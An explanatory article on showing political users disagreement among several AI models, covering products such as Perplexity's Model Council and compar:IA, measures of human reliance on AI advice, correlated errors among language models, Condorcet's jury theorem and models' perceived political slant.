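# Displaying disagreement among AI models and their uncertainty to political users

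## What these displays look like and how their effects are measured

A multi-model display shows answers to one question from two or more AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone who uses a single chatbot gets one fluent answer and doesn't see what a rival company's model would have written. Some designers show several models' answers side by side and point out where they conflict. Others use one model and have it state how sure it is, in words such as "probably" or as a percentage.

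Both approaches aim to reduce overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Overreliance is hard to notice in politics because a citizen who votes based on a chatbot's false claim about a tax may never learn it was false, whereas a programmer who accepts bad code finds out when the program crashes. Political questions also mix facts with values. Researchers need to know the correct answers to measure reliance, so they tend to study tasks like judging loan applications or picking out fake reviews, and any conclusions about politics must be inferred from those results.

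### Model Council at Perplexity and Microsoft

Suppose a voter asks three AI models whether laws that require photo identification at the polls lower turnout. One answers that they lower it slightly, another that the best studies show no measurable effect, and a third that the overall effect is near zero but larger among people without a driving licence.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, automated this kind of comparison on 5 February 2026 with a feature called Model Council, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. The feature sends the user's question to three models, which at launch included Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.0 from Google. A further model, the synthesiser, then reviews where the answers agree, identifies the differences, resolves discrepancies where possible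 and writes one consolidated answer, according to Shapiro's *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. The user also sees the three original answers and a list of findings that appeared in only one model's answer, according to lucijatomsic's *Perplexity just automated model testing*, a newsletter post from the week of the launch.

For the turnout question, the synthesiser might write that all three models put the effect at small or nil, that they differ on whether it is nil, and that only one mentioned driving licences. It might instead treat "slightly" and "no measurable effect" as equivalent, and the voter would then read a consensus, even though the same three answers could have been presented as a dispute. Perplexity uses one model both to resolve discrepancies and to display them, although these are different tasks.

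Microsoft followed on 30 March 2026 with a version for Researcher, the part of its office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long research reports. Its Council uses two models, while Perplexity's uses three. A Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) explains in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report at the same time, with their own facts and citations. A "judge model" then evaluates both reports and summarizes their key findings, where they agree or diverge, and what only one of them contains. Divergence includes differences of magnitude, framing or interpretation. This matters for politics because two reports can cite identical turnout figures and still leave a reader with opposite impressions of a voting law. Microsoft's *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to the administrators who manage the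 software, calls this summary a "cover letter". Both full reports stay available underneath it.

Researcher's default setting, Critique, also uses two models but doesn't show the user a comparison. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT drafts a report, Claude checks and improves it, and the user receives one document. The user can't tell whether the models disagreed about any sentence in it.

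Few citizens could have used either product when it came out. Perplexity limited Model Council to the web version and to subscribers on its Max plans, which cost individuals $200 a month by lucijatomsic's account, though Analytics Insight reported plans to extend it to the cheaper Pro tier. Microsoft's Council requires a Copilot licence, membership of the Frontier early-access programme and an administrator who has allowed Anthropic's models. Microsoft's roadmap entry for Council, *RM553213* (2026), showed general release moving from July to December 2026, with the feature still in development in August. Microsoft's November list of new Copilot features (2026) has no heading for it. Access may be looser in practice, as Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* reported that one test account on a business plan already showed the option.

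There is even less evidence about users. The launch post by gauravanand reports that Critique scored 7 points above the best previously published system on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, but it gives no results for Council. Neither the post nor Microsoft's help pages report a study of people reading the cover letters, and press accounts of Perplexity's launch mention no user study. The Critique scores measure the quality of a report, not what readers do with it.

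Perplexity's case for the feature rests on claims about readers. In Shapiro's account, users may move faster and with greater confidence when the models agree, and disagreement gives them a cue to investigate further. Experimenters can test both predictions with panels of AI advisers. But agreement justifies greater confidence only to the extent that the models do not make the same mistakes. In an article on AI advisers for executives, Thomson Reuters wrote that the most important research findings on systems of several AI agents concerned the danger of agreement rather than its power.

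### compar:IA and the blind comparison

The French government offers a free alternative with no synthesiser, a comparison site called compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024 under the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a visit that requires no account. The visitor ticks a box consenting to reuse of the data, types any question, and sees replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages and then vote for the answer they prefer. Only after that feedback does the site reveal which models wrote the answers, with a description of each and an estimate of the energy they used. The site presents these steps as chat, vote and reveal, under the heading "Don't trust the answers of a single AI". The team has begun extending the service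 to Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark.

By 7 February 2026, compar:IA offered 104 models and had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. Politics and government made up 6.43% of the team's count of prompts by topic, or close to 53,000 entries. Pix, a French platform for testing digital skills, has built the site into its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect over 1.5 million students to use it there in 2026.

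The team hides the models' names because blind comparison reduces the influence of brands and expectations. The team also believes that seeing two answers together makes it clear that a model's behaviour is "neither uniform nor neutral". A vote on compar:IA records only which answer someone preferred. A visitor who already believes that identification laws keep people from voting can pick the answer that agrees, and that vote will look the same as one cast for accuracy. Termignon and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the model ranking they publish from the votes reflects "relative user preferences rather than task-specific performance".

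Comparing models also works less well for recent events. The models on compar:IA are not connected to the web, and the site warns visitors that answers to questions about the news will draw on outdated information. Two models with old training data could both confidently describe a repealed law as current, and a visitor comparing them would see no sign of the error.

A tally compresses what the models wrote more than a summary does. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) presents a small web tool that puts any "top three" question to twelve models and counts their answers like an Olympic medal table. Before the count, another model decides which answers are the same. This is easy when the question is about Irish castles and the answers are "Rock of Cashel" and "Cashel Rock". On voter identification, it would be the most contestable step in the procedure, and a medal table would not show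 how the answers had been grouped.

### What a designer has to choose

Full answers let a reader check the synthesiser's work, but doing so means reading two or three reports on one question. Many readers will presumably stop at the cover letter. They then depend on one more model, whose errors are hard to catch because they concern what other models wrote. Microsoft puts the summary on top and keeps the full reports below, so readers can at least check it.

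Hiding model names prevents users from applying what they may know from experience, such as that a certain model handles statistics badly. On a political question, though, showing the names lets users dismiss an answer because of the company behind it, or go straight to the model that usually agrees with them. compar:IA's approach is a reasonable compromise because visitors judge the text before they learn its source.

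Another display is the disagreement flag, a mark or sentence shown when the models' answers conflict. compar:IA has none, so visitors must find any conflict by reading the answers. A designer who adds a flag must decide how large a difference should trigger it. If any difference in emphasis is enough, the flag will appear on nearly every political question and people will probably stop looking at it. If only a flat contradiction counts, the flag might not appear on the turnout question, where the difference between "slightly" and "no measurable effect" is small but matters to anyone arguing about the law.

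A single model can state its confidence in words or numbers. A word like "probably" is easy to read, but readers interpret it differently. A figure such as 70% may look more precise than the model's knowledge justifies, but people can check it against the model's past answers. Multi-model displays also express confidence, though less openly. Perplexity promised "a higher-confidence answer" in *Model Council in Perplexity*, its listing on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products. lucijatomsic described agreement among the three models as "high confidence". Agreement among all three models replaces a percentage here, but nobody has worked out what percentage it corresponds to.

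### Measuring whether a display helps

A company can easily ask its users whether they trust a display, but it learns little from their answers about whether the display helped them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experimental paper on how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes *trust*, an attitude of willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from *reliance*, which is whether people act on the advice. Trust and reliance can differ in a way that matters for partisans. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may place high trust in a system that aligns with them without having assessed its advice.

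Researchers therefore examine what users do with right and wrong advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting right advice. *Discrimination* is a user's ability to tell right advice from wrong, as distinct from how often they follow advice overall. One simple measure of discrimination subtracts the share of wrong advice a user follows from the share of right advice they follow. A user who follows 90% of both right and wrong advice scores zero, as does one who follows 10% of both.

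*Calibration* is a property of the advice rather than the user. Advice is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time. Good calibration does not guarantee that users can discriminate between right and wrong answers. A model that is right on 80 of 100 questions and labels every answer "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but those labels do not help users find the 20 mistakes.

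Researchers have only recently begun to measure these effects objectively, and few studies do so. Among 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what participants did. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. The most common domains were education, business and leisure, and politics was not listed. The reviewers counted seven positive effects of the studies' interventions on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six cases with no explicit effect. This poor record for design changes in general is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that a new display helps.

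Most of the studies have participants answer each question twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. Comparing the two answers allows finer measures, two of which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of answers the person corrected, out of those that were wrong at first when the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of answers the person kept, out of those that were right at first when the AI was wrong. A participant who learns from the AI but also gives way to it too readily can score high on the first measure and low on the second. For example, a participant who starts out wrong on 40 questions where the AI is right and corrects 30 of them scores 0.75 on the first. If the same participant starts out right on 10 questions where the AI is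 wrong and keeps only 4 of those answers, the second score is 0.40.

Both ratios require a single piece of advice, which a multi-model display does not always give. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and a user who picks either answer has followed an AI. An experimenter can still count how often users choose the correct answer, which random guessing would achieve half the time.

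### One hundred questions

Users' accuracy alone is a misleading measure of a display, though it is the most natural one. In the table's example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each user's own first answer differed from the AI's on every question. A user who rejects the AI's answer is therefore right exactly when the AI is wrong. The first user follows 70 of the AI's answers with no idea which are right, the second follows 90 just as blindly, the third follows 70 with some skill at choosing which to follow, and the last follows all 100.

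| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70, blindly | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| Follows 90, blindly | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 74 |
| Follows 70, with some skill | 65 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 80 |
| Follows all 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Say that a new display turns the first kind of user into the second. Accuracy rises from 62 to 74, a gain that any product team would be glad to report. Yet the user now catches 2 of the AI's errors where they used to catch 6. The display has taught nobody to spot a mistake. It has made people more obedient to an adviser that is usually right, and for blind followers obedience pays at a fixed rate. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and the user follows a share $r$ of its advice at random, accuracy is

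$$A(r) = pr + (1-p)(1-r),$$

which climbs with $r$ whenever $p$ is above one half. With $p$ at 0.8, every additional ten answers followed add six points to the score. An abstract from 2023, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (2023), states the general point: an intervention can raise accuracy purely by raising adherence, "without any ability to discern correct and wrong". The later journal article from the same line of work, Schoeffer and colleagues' *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), accordingly insists on keeping reliance behaviour and decision quality apart.

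The opposite error is also possible, and disagreement flags are especially prone to it. If a flag makes users warier of everything they read, so that they follow 70 answers instead of 90, the number of wrong answers they follow falls from 18 to 14. A researcher who looked only at overreliance would call that a success, even though accuracy fell by 12 points and discrimination stayed at zero.

Users who follow the same amount of advice can get very different results, depending on which advice they follow. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculated the range for an AI that is right two times in three. A user who follows two thirds of its advice can score anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. By the same reasoning, a user who follows 70 answers from the AI in the table can score between 50 and 90.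 The skilled user in the table follows 81% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice, a gap of 56 percentage points, while both blind users have no gap. Despite this considerable skill, that user scores 80, the same as a user who accepts everything.

This last comparison is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that displays will make citizens more critical. If a display cannot help people tell when the AI is wrong, and the AI is right more often than they are, they will be most accurate if they accept all its answers, including the wrong ones.

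Two experiments show how following an AI more differs in practice from relying on it appropriately. In a pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 people judged twelve loan applications with an AI that was right on eight. Participants followed the AI more when they were shown the expected profit or loss of each decision, and the increase was largest when the AI was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

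Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. The user who follows 90 answers blindly is an example. That user scores 74 where the AI alone would score 80, which suggests too little reliance. Yet 18 of the user's 26 errors come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as too much reliance. The definition also depends on hindsight. Accepting advice that was very likely right is sound even if the advice proves wrong, but the definition treats this the same as accepting a wild guess.

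Guo and colleagues separate how much people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own, and compare it with the level of an ideally rational person who has the same information. The rational person's expected score is the benchmark. Real users can lose points by following the AI too much or too little, which is *reliance loss*, or by following it on the wrong occasions, which is *discrimination loss*. The two users in the table who follow 70 answers have the same reliance level, so the 18-point difference between them comes entirely from discrimination. Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and in each found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

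These measures of reliance only work for questions with correct answers. Researchers may dispute whether voter identification laws lower turnout, but that question has an answer in principle. Whether a state should pass such a law depends on how a voter weighs access to the ballot against safeguards on it, so an experimenter can count the participants who adopt a model's recommendation but cannot score them as right or wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes the same difficulty with personal and moral advice, and cites earlier work in which AI advice swayed people's moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent. A voter swayed in this way would not count as overreliant in the researchers' sense, so none of their scores would record the influence.

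## Errors that language models share

Three models that agree about voter identification may have reached the same conclusion separately, or they may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. A multi-model display looks identical in both cases. Shared mistakes are a serious possibility because companies train their models on overlapping text and with similar methods. Researchers call errors *correlated* when models make them together more often than independent models would. The more common these errors are, the less a reader learns from seeing models agree.

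### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors across more than 350 models. Two of its three datasets came from public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the one from Stanford's Helm project covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, the team had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand as a standard of comparison.

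Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Overall agreement would have been a poor measure because two accurate models also give mostly the same answers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that correct answers converge because a question usually has only one correct answer but many possible wrong ones.

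Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would give the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. They matched 60% of the time on average. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance rate there is about 13%, but the models matched 42% of the time. All pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance rate. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, yet the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. A user who compared their answers to those questions would almost never have seen them disagree.

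When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or an architecture (the underlying network design). On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. The study estimates that on the Helm leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 13.5 points more of their joint errors than two average models do, while a shared developer adds only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points, so a shared developer matters more than accuracy there but less on Helm. Perplexity's Model Council uses leading models from three companies, which avoids the similarity within one company's models but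 not the similarity among accurate ones.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt the unprepared, and two students who had never met would also fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others. Agreement on a tempting error misleads someone reading a display as much as agreement on an inherited one, but the difference matters to a designer because adding a model from another company does not correct a tempting error.

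Models also share errors in law, a subject closer to politics. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of the questions. This is an argument for showing every answer, but readers benefit only if they can recognise the correct one when most of the models contradict it.

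A synthesiser may not recognise a shared error. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the rest. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A synthesiser that resolves discrepancies would presumably favour the answers it would have given.

### Measurements on newer models

Stronger models released since that study still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model judged which reply was better in 400 pairs of chatbot replies. The models matched the trusted answers 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same pairs. They made errors together 7.7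 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what such a correlation does to agreement. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, both models are wrong on about 4.8% of questions instead of 0.6%. On a question with two options, models that are both wrong also agree. When the two models agree, they are therefore right about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99% if their errors were independent. Since one of these models alone is right 92%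 of the time, a second model's agreement makes an answer about three percentage points more likely to be right.

The three models did worse on 300 pairs of replies that tested judgements about safety. They averaged 71%, and their majority vote scored lower, at 68%.

Researchers also express shared errors as an effective number of models. For $n$ models with average error correlation $\bar\rho$, Hossain and colleagues calculate it as

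$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Three models with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. This figure shows how misleading it can be to count how many models agree, though it doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

The discount grows with the size of the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human readers counted as the correct answer. By the formula above, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Had they erred independently, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one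 expected under independence. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people read differently, which are also common in political texts, so some of these "errors" may be defensible minority readings.

Evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that, on a mixture of subjects, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder exam, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 openly available models and found that mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted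 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by a second method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. (The team read these verdicts from the models' internal activity, not from their written answers.) The formula accounts for this weak effect, because changing the partner model also changes the partner's error rate, which often matters more than the correlation.

Weak models make different errors from strong ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent models doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 still did better without the small models, at 93.3%.

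Most of these tests offered fixed options, whereas people usually ask chatbots open questions. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers a set of 330 maths problems without answer options. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas only about 2% would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. When Chen put graduate-level science questions in open form instead of multiple choice, the share that every model got wrong reached 12.7%. But models can give different wrong answers to an open question, and a reader would then at least see that they disagree.

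Models also share errors in forecasting, an open-ended task that matters in politics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, so the difference between models and humans may be smaller than it appears.

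A user with only one chatbot might ask it the same question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which people asked the older model GPT-4.1 hard science questions fifty times each. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the replies agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Repeating a question shows how consistently a model gives an answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

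### Condorcet's theorem and a three-model example

A theorem published in 1785 by the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet gives a mathematical basis for trusting agreement among many advisers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each adviser independently picks the correct one with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half. As the number of advisers grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty. If $p$ is 70%, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three advisers and 93.8% of the time with 14, when a coin toss settles ties. The majority does better than a single adviser because advisers who err independently tend to err on different questions, so the others can outvote them.

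Take three independent models that are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions about election law. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and all three are wrong with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. They are therefore unanimous on 37% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right with probability

$$\frac{0.343}{0.343 + 0.027} = 92.7\%.$$

On the other 63% of questions they split two to one. Now suppose that on half of all questions the models merely copy one shared answer, which is also right 70% of the time. No single model has become better or worse. But all the copied questions now produce unanimity, and 30% of those unanimous answers are wrong. Overall, a unanimous answer is right with probability

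$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.343 + 0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.37 + 0.5 \times 1} = 76.1\%.$$

| Models copy a shared answer | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are right | Questions with a 2–1 split | Majority answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 92.7% | 63% | 78.4% |
| On half of questions | 68.5% | 76.1% | 31.5% | 74.2% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

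Copying halves the number of splits, so a voter who uses the display every day sees far more agreement, and the display looks more reassuring. But a unanimous answer is now wrong about one time in four, up from about one in fourteen without copying. The display doesn't show which answers were copied.

Copying on half the questions gives any two of the models an error correlation of exactly 0.5, slightly below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among their three leading models. Those models were much more accurate than 70%, so their unanimous answers were right more often than those in the table. Even so, as in the example, agreement adds little to the accuracy of a single model when errors overlap this much.

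### What the user sees

Condorcet's theorem concerns whether the majority is right, but a user sees only how the advisers divide. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compare the two. They define *visible dissent* as a split with at least two advisers on each side, because a single dissenter may simply have made a mistake. By this definition the three-model example has no visible dissent at all, since it takes at least four advisers. For $K$ independent advisers who are each right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1 - p$, the probability of visible dissent is

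$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - \left(q^K + K\,p\,q^{K-1}\right) - \left(p^K + K\,q\,p^{K-1}\right).$$

The first bracket is the probability that at most one adviser is right, and the second is the probability that at most one is wrong. In every other outcome, at least two advisers are right and at least two are wrong.

With 20 independent advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split on most questions. A user who treated every split as a failure of the panel would therefore usually doubt a majority that is almost always right. Adding advisers makes this mistake more common, because a split becomes nearly certain as the panel grows.

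As a panel grows, a split and a correct majority both approach certainty, and which does so faster depends on whether the advisers are more or less than 80% accurate. If each adviser is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q$, the chance that a large panel of $K$ advisers avoids a split shrinks roughly like $p^K$, while the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{pq})^K$. The rates are equal when $p = 2\sqrt{pq}$, or $p = 4q$, which is 80% accuracy. At 80% or above, a correct majority is more likely than a split for any number of advisers. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely, starting with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and six at 60%.

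Magic Numbers already polls twelve models for its tally. If each model answered 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors were independent, the models would visibly disagree on more than 91% of the questions.

Sasahara and colleagues present the 80% boundary as a reference point for experiments, not a rule for when to hide disagreement. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to which side of the boundary a question falls on. In their example, 14 advisers are 51% accurate on half the questions and 89% accurate on the rest, for an average of 70%. A correct majority is then more likely than a split, but the reverse is true when accuracy is 70% on every question.

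The size of a split also carries information. With 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, the majority is right 93.8% of the time before anyone sees the votes. After an 8–6 split, that falls to 84.5%, so a user who becomes less confident on seeing such a narrow margin is reasoning correctly. For a margin of $d$ votes, the probability that the majority is right is

$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}.$$

This formula depends only on the margin between the two sides. If the models are independent and equally accurate, a vote of eight to six is exactly as convincing as a vote of two to none. A headline such as "eight of 14 models agree" would make the evidence seem stronger than it is. A designer who reports the vote would do better to show both sides of the count and the estimated chance that the majority is right.

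Shared errors distort the picture in the other direction by making splits rarer. In simulations of 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, Sasahara and colleagues found visible dissent on 95% of questions when the advisers were independent, 82.5% when they shared a moderate common influence, and 63% when that influence was strong. All 14 advisers were wrong on about one question in 20 million when independent, one in 2,000 under moderate influence, and one in 66 under strong influence. These panels were synthetic, and the researchers also constructed a case in which correlated advisers split more often than independent ones. Still, if real models split much less often than their accuracy predicts, a designer has reason to suspect shared errors. The designer first has to rule out easy questions and differences in accuracy between the models, which can have the same effect.

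Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. The check presents a claim and its opposite separately to each model, for instance that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A company could run the same check with "this law lowers turnout" and "this law does not lower turnout". The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers contain no contradiction. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check alone could prove only that at least 11% were.

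### Correlation neglect

A voter who knew how often the models in the table copied would be 76% confident in a unanimous answer, compared with 93% for a voter who assumed the models were independent. Treating sources that share errors as independent evidence is called *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a mathematical model, describes someone who treats their own information and the AI's as independent when the two overlap. For example, if a voter and a chatbot both draw on the same newspaper article, a voter who treats the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence counts that article twice.

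People neglected correlation between sources before they consulted chatbots. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments with 240 American adults in each. One experiment used student essays about a proposed tax policy in Sweden. The first group read four essays in favour, each citing a different economic foundation, and one against. The second group read the same mix, but the four favourable essays all cited the same foundation. The third group read one essay on each side.

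Participants then rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. Four favourable essays with separate sources raised the rating by 12 points over a single favourable essay, and four that shared one source raised it by 11. Participants could pick the sources out of a list afterwards, so inattention doesn't explain the small difference.

In a version about the Japanese economy, the researchers first asked whether articles were more believable when they had separate sources or when they all cited the same one. Half the participants chose separate sources, but they did not reliably apply this principle when they then read the articles. Articles that shared a source still raised their confidence by 14 points, compared with 20 points for articles with separate sources, and the difference was not statistically significant in this smaller group.

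Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Participants could have assumed that several writers chose the same source because it was the best one. They also discounted a shared source when the reason to do so was obvious. In the last experiment, the articles reported that a bear had appeared at a high school, and four reports based on one witness were 19 points less convincing than four based on different witnesses. The question of how a law affects turnout is more like the one about Swedish tax policy, because readers of both depend on other people's interpretation of data.

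There is less evidence about AI advice, but it points the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants saw separate AI assessments of different kinds of input, along with the AI's combined advice. The researchers made the combined advice right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Participants still followed the advice more when the assessments agreed. The experiments with larger panels address how people respond when several AI advisers are unanimous.

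The experiments by Yousif and colleagues give little reason to expect that a general warning, such as "these models may share errors", would help much. When the team told participants to pay attention to the sources and asked them to recall these before giving a rating, a shared source still raised confidence by 11 points, compared with 14 for separate sources. A more promising display might show how often unanimous answers from these particular models have been wrong on similar questions, so that users wouldn't have to work out the correlation themselves.

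### Questions the theorem does not cover

Condorcet's theorem requires advisers who are right more often than chance, and AI models may not be on some political questions. For example, a popular myth might appear in their training data far more often than its correction. Suppose three independent models are each right only 30% of the time on such questions. All three would agree on 37% of the questions, the same share as for models that are right 70% of the time, but their unanimous answer would be wrong 92.7% of the time. Adding more such models would make the majority more likely to be wrong. Users cannot detect this problem from the pattern of splits, because the formula for visible dissent gives the same result when $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

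Like the measures of reliance, the theorem also needs a question with a correct answer, such as how a voter identification law affects turnout. Whether a state should have such a law is not that kind of question, so a model has no defined probability of being "right" about it, and adding models cannot bring a majority closer to the truth. If every model recommends repeal, they may agree because they share political leanings.

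Sasahara and colleagues restrict their framework to questions with a correct answer for this reason, and warn that a system that treats a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from its users. They argue that an AI system should not decide alone which questions have a correct answer. This is often hard to decide because people combine factual questions and questions of value in a single sentence. A voter who asks whether identification laws are unfair because they lower turnout is asking both whether the laws lower turnout and whether that is unfair. Three models that answer "yes" may agree on only one of these points.

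## Political leanings that models share

Models that share political leanings can agree about a voter identification law without sharing any factual mistake. Researchers who measure these leanings need a standard other than correctness, and two tests from 2026 used very different ones. In June, the Washington Post reported that most leading models lean left, including Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI. In October, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that five of six models stay in the political middle ground.

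### What counts as a neutral answer

The Post used questions from a project by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University. The project counted an answer as neutral if ordinary readers, on average, saw no slant in it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then judged the slant of the answers. The raters compared answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

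On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. When asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers placed its answer on the left. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides.

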